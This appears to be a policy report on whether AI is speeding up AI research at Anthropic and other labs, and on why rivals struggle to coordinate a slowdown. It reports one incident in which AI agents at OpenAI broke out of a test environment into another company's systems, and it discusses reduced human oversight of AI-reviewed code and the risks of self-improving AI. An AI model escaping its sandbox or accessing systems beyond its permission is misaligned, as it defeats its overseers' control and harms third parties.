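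If METR is right, AI must be helping individual researchers far more than Kwa calculated. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Capabilities depend on both training compute and software. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Improving software requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times.

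Anthropic employees have informally reported a twelvefold gain, close to Cotra's tenfold figure and far above Kwa's 2.5. Kwa's figure is lower partly because he used data from the second quarter of 2026 and assumed that AI helped only with code. The answer also depends heavily on assumptions about what limits research. Cotra's figure would be too high if AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

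AI may have caused less of the speedup. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, when AI agents were still too weak to have been the cause. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, when they had one of about the same size. Perhaps Anthropic was later to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning. That would also help explain why METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models.

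OpenAI's falling loss may have an ordinary cause too. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Fixing the problem in early 2026 let it apply two years of human research at once and use computing power it had been unable to exploit. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model it trained at that time as two years of research coming to fruition.

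Each of these explanations is plausible for one company. It would be something of a coincidence if delayed gains reached both companies within months of each other, just as AI took over most of the coding. But AI companies often solve similar problems at similar times. METR agrees with nostalgebraist that AI was not the only cause in late 2025, so they differ mainly over what has sustained the pace since. A delayed gain should produce one jump followed by steady progress, whereas the pace should keep rising if AI is the cause and keeps getting better at research. A year of data is too little for outsiders to distinguish these patterns, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% estimate.

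On the public evidence, AI is probably contributing substantially to the acceleration of AI progress at Anthropic. It is much less certain whether AI accounts for most of the acceleration there or at other companies.

### Would the loop sustain itself?

If AI did all AI research on a fixed number of chips, better software would let those chips do more research, which would improve the software further. But each improvement would be harder to find than the last. Economists describe the balance between these effects with a returns parameter, *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

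| *r* | Research needed for the next doubling of efficiency, relative to the last | Time it takes, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 35% longer |
| 1.0 | 2 times | The same |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 11% less |

Each doubling of efficiency doubles the amount of research that AI can do in a day, but acceleration sustains itself only if *r* is above 1. At *r* = 1.2, the next doubling requires 1.78 times as much research as the last one, so it takes 1.78/2, or 89%, of the time. After five doublings, the time per doubling has fallen to 56% of what it was at the start. At *r* = 0.7, the next doubling requires 2.69 times as much research, so it takes 35% longer than the last one, and after five doublings the time per doubling has risen to 4.4 times what it was at the start.

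In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought used values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. Progress would slow at the bottom of that range and accelerate sharply at the top. Estimates like these are also based on past research by people, and returns may differ when AI does the work.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models how AI progress could accelerate itself while AI still does only part of the research. In the model, acceleration is self-sustaining if each extra point on Epoch's index raises research effort by more than 15%. Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive. The paper roughly estimates from the previous two years of progress that the true figure was lower.

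Cotra's higher estimate of AI's contribution does not clearly change this. If AI had raised research effort tenfold while the record on Epoch's index rose by 21 points, the average gain would be about 12% a point. Part of the tenfold gain came earlier, and labour is only one part of research effort, so the real average was probably lower. However, the gain per point may have been rising during the year, and the paper describes its calibration as very rough. Two of its authors wrote in a July 2026 note for METR that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

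The main objection to a self-sustaining loop is that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A thousand AI researchers who share the chips that once served a hundred people will spend much of their time waiting for results. Suppose that labour and experiments matter equally, so that doubling the labour alone raises research input by only about 41%. Then with *r* = 1.2 each doubling of efficiency would take 26% longer than the last, instead of 11% less, and *r* would have to exceed 2 for the loop to sustain itself. (An estimate of *r* that already allows for a fixed supply of chips would not need this correction.)

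It therefore matters how far labour can replace computing power, but past data do not settle this. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour could readily replace computing power in one version of their model, but not in another that accounted for the need for experiments to grow along with the largest models.

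Anthropic's experience in 2026 is new evidence on this point. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if extra AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress, computing power cannot be as strict a limit as some economists have supposed. It might still become a strict limit later, and some improvements may work only in larger models, so a developer would need more chips to find them. Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is much closer than he had thought, but that an intelligence explosion afterwards is only moderately more likely and far from inevitable.

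People could also be a bottleneck. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review of that code began to slow the company down. Anthropic might remove this limit by letting AI review the code, but humans would then have less oversight of the systems building its next model.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that when organisations share improvements, research can become self-amplifying across the group even if it is not self-amplifying within any one of them. Developers learn from each other's papers and hire each other's staff, so a company that measured only its own returns could miss this effect.

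### What developers know and what they do not

A frontier developer knows how good its unreleased models are, how much computing power its experiments use and how quickly its researchers are getting results. Outsiders see little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Readers can see METR's conclusions but cannot check the reasoning behind the most important ones.

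The omissions can change the impression a report gives. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. The private version described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

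The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at about this point. The company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic said in a November stock-market filing that it might imminently meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who had not seen the redacted material, thought Anthropic had already met it.

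Even people with access to the private data are uncertain. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to put it together. They cannot observe how quickly the company would have progressed without AI. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident that AI was not yet doubling its pace of progress, because its most concrete tests had begun to *saturate*, meaning models scored so well that the tests could no longer measure further improvement.

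Each developer also has detailed data only on itself. Without knowing what OpenAI did in 2024, Anthropic cannot easily tell whether its own jump in late 2025 was the same gain OpenAI had made earlier, and OpenAI has the same difficulty without knowing what Anthropic did. Data from both would help separate the effect of using AI for research from gains each company would have made anyway.

More data would be less helpful for predicting what happens after full automation. No developer has run a research programme without people, so none has measured *r* under those conditions. The pace of research also doesn't indicate how dangerous the resulting systems would be. Anthropic says it is least certain whether AI systems that build their own successors would solve the problem of keeping them aligned with human intentions, or would pass on small faults that grow with each generation. A developer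 could get better evidence by automating more of its research and observing the results, but it would be taking some of the risk it wanted to measure.

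## How sure can anyone be that rivals would slow down too?

By early December 2026, an American frontier developer could be fairly confident that the people running its main American rivals would like everyone to slow down together. It had less reason to believe that they were free to do so, that anyone would notice if one of them cheated, or that Chinese developers would join in.

These doubts compound. A rival slows only if it wants to, is able to, and keeps its word when others might not notice a breach. Even then, the slowdown achieves little if someone outside the deal catches up. Suppose a developer gives each of these four things an 80% chance of going well, given that the ones before it did. The chance that all four go well is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If an outsider who catches up is as bad as a rival who never slowed, this figure is the *q* of the worked example. A developer that is 80% sure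 of self-acceleration needs a *q* of at least 36%, so 41% is enough. A developer that is only 50% sure needs 67%, so it would have to be just over 90% confident about each of the four.

The least favorable answer also limits *q*. If a developer sees only a 40% chance that a rival would keep its word when unobserved, *q* cannot exceed 40%. Extra rivals lower *q* further if they decide independently. With three such rivals, each 80% likely to slow down, the chance that all three do is 51%. If a single law would bind all three instead, and is 80% likely to pass and work, the chance stays at 80%.

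### Would rivals want to slow?

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that "maybe it would be good to have a bit of a slightly slower pace", but that this "would require some coordination". Amodei thought AI might surpass people at everything within a year or two, and said he would prefer Hassabis's timeline of five to ten. When the interviewer suggested he could just slow down, Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with them. He said that if the United States stopped selling them chips, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out".

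Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reports that in another session, someone asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. He answered, "I think so." That condition is very demanding, and neither man promised anything.

Anthropic came closer to a commitment in June, when it said it expected to slow down if others verifiably did. But this applied only "if such systems existed", meaning systems that would let developers confirm that others around the world had really slowed and that nobody was using the slowdown to get ahead in secret. Nobody had built such systems yet. Anthropic added that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes, but it left all three open.

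The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* does not commit any company to slowing down. Its signatories, who later numbered 1,386, include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording and that pacing was "in everyone's interest" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

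The situation that journalists and analysts describe is usually a stag hunt, although they often call it a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would want to take advantage of a rival that slowed down. According to Transformer, each executive would prefer to slow down, but none will do it alone. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage.

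The executives' statements may not reveal their real preferences. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing three days before its June essay, and released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models five days after it. The paper also reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, accused the company of seeking government intervention to protect its position, and that one industry analyst asked whether it wanted to slow competitors while it caught its breath.

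Releasing a model is consistent with a promise to slow only if others do, so none of this proves bad faith. But a joint pause tends to preserve the existing ranking, which gives the leader a selfish reason to propose one and its rivals a reason to be suspicious. Similar statements from several competitors are therefore better evidence of good faith than a statement from the leader alone. By the time four companies endorsed a slower pace in September, there was a fairly strong case that their leaders at least wanted the option to slow down.

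### What do the companies' safety policies promise?

Frontier developers publish policies on what they will do as their models become more dangerous. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The commitment did not depend on what competitors did. Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

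The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* argues that if one developer paused to make its systems safer while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and makes three commitments that depend on what competitors do.

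| Situation | What Anthropic would need to know | What it commits to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their risk reduction, and delay until it can |
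| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or that has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress. The commitments to delay therefore apply only at about the point where AI would already be substantially speeding up its own development.

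Anthropic's two commitments to delay also leave out the case that matters most in a race. If even one close competitor is careless, Anthropic neither has a clear lead nor faces only careful rivals, so neither commitment applies. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but this sets no threshold that rivals could hold it to.

Both of Anthropic's commitments to delay require good evidence about competitors' unreleased models and safeguards, which competitors mostly keep secret. Under strategic uncertainty, Anthropic therefore has no obligation to wait, even if a rival is in fact careful but cannot show it. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement.

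OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made some of their safeguards depend on other companies. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI could relax its own requirements if another developer released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully add to overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

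Such clauses can stabilise either caution or carelessness. If every company's strictest safeguards depended on everyone else's, the companies could all follow their policies whether all of them were careful or none were. They would still need some way to move together from carelessness to caution.

### Could rivals slow if they wanted to?

A chief executive who wants to slow down has to persuade investors, who by 2026 had very large sums at stake. Axios estimated that summer that roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to AI, and that a record one-third of American wealth depended on those same shares. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to list at valuations above $1 trillion, although Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of US economic output in 2027, so a slowdown would affect people well beyond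 the companies' shareholders.

Coordination removes only part of this pressure. If all developers slow together, none loses its place to a competitor, but they all give up some growth that investors have already paid for. A company could therefore trust its rivals completely and still face a shareholder revolt. Its rivals have to consider that possibility when they judge its promises.

Governments can make slowing easier or harder. According to researchers at Fudan University, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company withdrew both models from every customer. Nolan reported that the models stayed offline for several weeks and that officials also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Washington can evidently act quickly to stop a company from selling a model, but these orders covered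 only access to finished models and left companies free to train the next ones.

The US government also has reasons to want fast AI development. In May 2026 the Defense Department reached agreements with eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on classified networks. An executive order the following month favoured voluntary partnerships with developers over mandatory approval before release. OpenAI argued in June that elected governments, rather than any single company, should determine the pace of AI development. That makes OpenAI's willingness to slow down depend on a government that had shown little interest in asking developers to do so.

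### What may competitors lawfully agree?

Even if American companies had willing investors and a neutral government, they might break the law by agreeing to slow. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds, notably agreements to restrict output, as illegal *per se*, which means they don't consider any justification. Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a court might see a coordinated pause as an agreement to restrict output, since rivals would be promising one another to hold back new products.

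The companies' legal risk depends on the scheme's design. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and tells the others, who pause work on similar models until the danger has been investigated and dealt with. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, antitrust law is little obstacle because there is no agreement. If the companies sign a formal pact, they risk *per se* condemnation. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same outside auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. That is easier to defend than a pact, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's product.

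The features that make a pause credible to rivals also make it look like a cartel to a court. Binding commitments, duties to notify, compliance checks and penalties for cheating are all evidence of an agreement and its terms. The statements companies can safely make are the ones that reassure rivals least. This may be one reason public commitments have been vague so far, since the more precisely a company says what it would do if named competitors slowed, the more its statement resembles an offer.

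Even if a court agreed to weigh benefits against harms, it might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by state attorneys general, which a friendly federal government could not stop.

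Chatbot subscribers soon brought such a lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the Associated Press reported in September 2026. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing amounted to an illegal agreement. On Felstead's analysis, the plaintiffs have a hard case to make, since companies that reach the same view separately have not agreed to anything. Still, the suit shows that even public statements carry some legal risk.

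Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks on safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. They disagree partly about what companies need to discuss. Companies can share research on safeguards with little legal risk, but an agreement about when to release models is central to what antitrust law forbids. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust*, published in November, most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already opened an inquiry into their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead would like new guidelines to state when courts should weigh a pause on its merits.

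Guidance would reduce the legal doubt but not end it, because private plaintiffs could still sue. A law requiring every developer to stop at a given level of capability would remove nearly all of the doubt, since companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation of this general kind, including speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. A law would also make it much less important whether rivals are willing to slow down, at least within one country.

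### Would anyone notice if a rival kept going?

Customers can see when a company stops releasing models. Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. Competitors could check that nothing new appeared, but they could not see whether Anthropic was training its next models more slowly. A developer that uses its own unreleased models for research can keep accelerating without selling anything.

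Outsiders sometimes learn of unreleased models only by accident. After AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that one of the models involved, a research prototype it had never intended to release, was more capable than anything it had released.

Anthropic considers arms control harder for AI than for earlier technologies, even if the goal is only to detect violations rather than prove compliance. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and the chips and electricity they use have many innocent purposes. The temptation to cheat is also greater, because whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that rivals can build a working inspection system, but adds that such systems took decades to create.

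Researchers at Fudan University are more pessimistic. In June 2026 they found no agreed standards for verifying a slowdown and no independent body to apply them. They expect verification to become even harder as frontier AI spreads to classified military networks. They also doubt that the nuclear precedent applies, because arms treaties dealt with weapons that changed slowly. AI developers update their models every few months or weeks, so several generations could pass while governments negotiated over one.

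How much a developer could gain by cheating depends on how long the cheating goes undetected. Suppose two equal developers agree to slow to half the past year's pace, which was about 21 points on Epoch AI's index, and one secretly continues at full speed. The cheat would be between 2 and 3 points ahead after three months and about 5 points ahead after six, a quarter of a normal year's progress. The gap would grow faster if the cheat's progress sped up its further progress. The honest developer would have time to respond if it found out within a few weeks, but might not if it took a year. In late 2026, no developer could count on discovering a rival's change of pace within weeks.

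### Would China slow?

American developers most often cite China as their reason for not slowing down. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. Amodei welcomed the channel. It could help the two governments avoid misreading an accident, but it includes no promise about the pace of development.

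Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and accounts of what they agreed differ. Trump said they saw a need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included that agreement.

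These accounts are compatible, but they do not amount to common knowledge. Each government can later say that it never accepted the other's version. All three accounts also concern control over AI systems, and a state could maintain that control, or believe it was doing so, while developing the systems as fast as possible.

The analysis from Fudan University offers a Chinese scholarly view, not official policy. Its writers argue that major states regard rapid AI progress as a core security interest and that none is inclined to restrict itself voluntarily. They think a pause led by companies could become a tool of competition between states. This is good evidence that Chinese experts do not expect anyone to slow down alone. It is weaker evidence about whether China would slow down if the United States verifiably did too, a joint step the writers treat as impractical rather than undesirable.

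China might also distrust an American offer to slow down. Anthropic refuses to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but it has no similar rule against foreign intelligence work. The Fudan University analysis cites a Financial Times report that the company had placed six engineers at the US National Security Agency to help the agency use Mythos, including for offensive cyber operations. The Chinese government may see an appeal for restraint from the same company as an attempt to protect an American lead.

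Amodei's own proposals give some support to that reading. He wants the United States to seek international coordination with China on safety while maintaining its limits on chip exports, and he opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His argument is coherent, because if export controls keep China far enough behind, American companies can slow down without its consent and still stay ahead. But a plan that relies on keeping a rival behind gives the rival no reason to slow down too. This resembles the Subversion world in Roussel and colleagues' model, where only the leader pauses.

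Chinese leaders similarly doubt whether the United States would keep an agreement. Transformer argued in January that, given Trump's actions and rhetoric, any agreement that depended on trusting the United States to keep its word looked unachievable. The talks later that year suggest that some agreement is possible, but they have not shown whether either side would give something up to honour one.

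### Who would stay outside?

Even if the leading American and Chinese developers slowed, others might continue. Many Chinese companies, and some elsewhere, release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Axios reported in the summer of 2026 that Chinese open-weight models were closing the gap with the best American ones and putting advanced capabilities beyond the control of any single company or government. A developer that stops training new open-weight models cannot recall the ones it has already released, and other people can keep improving them.

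Fudan University's researchers go further and argue that thousands of start-ups, university laboratories and open-source groups make a comprehensive pause impossible. That is true but may not matter much, because a slowdown at the frontier fails only if someone who hasn't slowed down reaches the frontier before the slowdown ends. Few organisations can afford the computing power still needed to train the most capable models. Anthropic's condition therefore covers only developers at or near the frontier.

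How soon a developer outside the agreement catches up depends on how far behind it is and how much the leaders slow down. Suppose the best outsider is six months behind and everyone has been advancing at the same speed. If the leaders stop completely, the outsider catches up in six months. If they halve their pace, it takes a year, and if they slow by a quarter, two years. Copying is usually easier than discovering, which would shorten these times, but an outsider that has been learning from the leaders' new models would have fewer to learn from, which would slow it down. A moderate slowdown can therefore last much longer than a pause before an outsider catches up.

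Hassabis explained why he had not signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4. He asked who would have monitored the halt, and said it would have needed the whole world, including China. He also imagined a ten-year moratorium during which chips and data centres kept improving. When it ended, a talented programmer at home might have the computing power of a data centre, and far more people could build dangerous systems than before. This objection about computing power is much stronger against a decade-long ban on training than against a slowdown of a year or two, and it would not apply if the agreement also limited the growth of computing power.

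The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security shows how hard it is to get everyone to agree to even modest commitments. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

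A company that stayed out of the Paris Call might still be willing to slow. Google's leaders had endorsed a slower pace two months earlier, and a company might object to the wording or prefer to wait for Washington. Signing is also weak evidence of willingness to slow, because the Call required so little. The Call does show that the views of a company's staff are an unreliable guide to what the company will sign. Meta's chief AI scientist and several senior people at Google and Google DeepMind had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and a rival trying to predict either company's behaviour has to guess how much influence these people have.

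## What do experiments show about groups that face each kind?

In laboratory experiments, researchers can change one kind of uncertainty and keep everything else the same, which nobody can do with real AI companies. But the players are mostly students, the sums of money are small, and the games are not about AI. The results also look contradictory at first, because doubt about the facts destroys cooperation in some experiments and makes no difference in others.

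### Doubt about where the danger begins

A group can be unsure how bad a catastrophe would be, or unsure how much it must do to prevent one. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, compared the two. Four hundred students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten, and each could put up to 20 poker chips into a common pool. Ten of a player's chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool fell short of a threshold, everyone lost a much larger sum. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

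| What players did not know | Chips needed | Loss if the group fell short | Average pool | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

After the players had contributed, a spinning wheel picked a value from a range in which every value was equally likely. Not knowing the size of the loss did no harm. But of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold, 16 contributed too little to have any chance of reaching it. The other four had chances of between 7% and 20%, and all four failed.

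Without a threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A cheap chip costs its buyer €0.10 and returns only €0.05 to that player, although it earns the group as a whole €0.50, so each player earns the most by contributing nothing.

A known threshold of 150 chips changes this. Suppose the other nine players contribute 15 chips each, making 135. The tenth can complete the pool by buying ten cheap chips and five expensive ones for €6, and gets €0.75 of that back. For a net cost of €5.25, the player avoids losing €15. But if nobody else contributes, one player's 20 chips cannot reach the threshold, and buying any wastes money. Contributing is now worthwhile only if the others contribute too, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. In his theoretical work on climate treaties, Barrett wrote that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement". Doubt about the size of the loss was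 harmless because paying €5.25 to avoid it is worthwhile whether the loss is €10 or €20.

Uncertainty about the threshold removes the incentive to contribute. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each chip after the hundredth lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the player who buys the chip. With the usual €0.05 per chip, the player gains €0.20, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so they would all be better off if they contributed 200 chips between them. But each player gains by leaving the expensive chips to the others. Without expensive chips, the pool cannot exceed 100 and catastrophe is certain, so even the cheap chips are no longer worth buying.

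Uncertainty about the threshold also made promises unreliable. Players who did not know the threshold proposed higher targets than players who did, about 167 chips instead of 150, but contributed about half as much. Roughly four in five gave less than they had pledged, compared with one in 50 of those who knew the threshold. In a later questionnaire, players who knew the threshold reported more trust in each other, because they could see that the others had good reason to keep their word. Fundamental uncertainty had thus added to strategic uncertainty. Knowing the threshold did not remove all strategic uncertainty. In both groups that failed despite having full information, one person had contributed far less than promised.

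By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip is worth buying only if the group knows the threshold to within a range no wider than 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with 500 students and five ranges centred on 150.

| Possible thresholds | Value of an expensive chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
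|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05, if it completes the pool | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between the second and third rows, where the value of an expensive chip falls below its €1 price. With thresholds of 145 to 155, the six groups that were not certain to escape the loss still had at least a 30% chance of escaping it. When the range was five chips wider at each end, no group succeeded. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 30 removes 70% of the uncertainty, but it did not save any group. Better measurement can therefore have no effect until the range is narrow enough, and then have a large one.

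In AI, the threshold might be the level of capability at which progress becomes self-sustaining or developers lose control of their systems. Developers might all agree that this point exists without knowing whether it is six months or six years away. Each month that one developer delays then slightly lowers the danger for everyone, while that developer alone bears the loss. In the worked example, the developer doubted only whether the danger existed, but doubt about how much slowing is needed can stop cooperation even among developers who are sure the danger exists.

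Having only a few large players might help. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* argues that if the world cannot stay below a known limit without cuts by large emitters such as China and the United States, each has its own reason to cut once it is confident that enough others will. A handful of frontier developers could be in the same position, but only if they knew roughly where the limit was.

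### What if the facts become clearer later?

Knowledge of a threshold would probably improve over time, after doubt about it had damaged cooperation. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether groups could recover. At the University of Western Australia, 240 people played a game in groups of six. Each started with $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total missed the threshold, each member lost 90% of their remaining money.

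Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of the groups that didn't know the threshold received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156 or $108–$132.

| Information about the threshold | Average total contributed | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Known from the start | $119 | 9 of 10 |
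| Uncertain, no warning | $101 | 3 of 10 |
| Uncertain, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 4 of 10 |
| Uncertain, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 7 of 10 |

Only the more precise warning clearly raised contributions. With ten groups in each condition, the difference between seven successes and three could be due to chance, but the increase in contributions after the warning probably was not, so late information can apparently still help. But only two of the ten groups that received the precise warning raised the $132 that would have made them safe, at just $22 per player.

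In all these games the players knew how likely each possible threshold was, but nobody knows those probabilities for AI. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that uncertainty was most harmful when players did not know the probabilities. Groups benefited when members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

Such signals also matter when players start from unequal positions, as AI developers do. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which a computer made half of each group contribute the maximum for three rounds and the other half contribute nothing. Once the players could choose, those who had kept their money still gave less. Letting everyone make non-binding pledges greatly improved the groups' chances of reaching the threshold, because the richer players could offer to make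 up the difference and the poorer players were willing to believe them. But the players knew the threshold in that game, which gave the richer ones a reason to keep their word.

### Doubt about the prize and doubt about the other players

*An Experimental Study of Uncertainty in Coordination Games* (Ioannou and Makris, 2019) compared doubt about payoffs with doubt about how many people were playing. In an online game, 220 students at the University of Southampton each received £12 and could pay a fee to try for a £12.50 prize. If enough people paid, everyone who had paid got the prize. Otherwise, they lost the fee. Some sessions set the fee at £9 and required 16 people to pay for the prize to be awarded, while others set it at £10 and required 15.

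In the first version of the game, players knew that there were 17 of them and how large the prize was. In the second, they knew the number of players but received only a rough hint about the prize and the number of payments needed. In the third, they knew the prize but not the number of players, which a computer drew at random around an average of 17.

When players knew everything, 34 of 68 paid the fee. When they were unsure about the prize, 31 of 68 did. But when they were unsure how many others were playing, only 4 of 84 paid. Doubt about the number of players had the same effect in further sessions with groups of about four and about 19.

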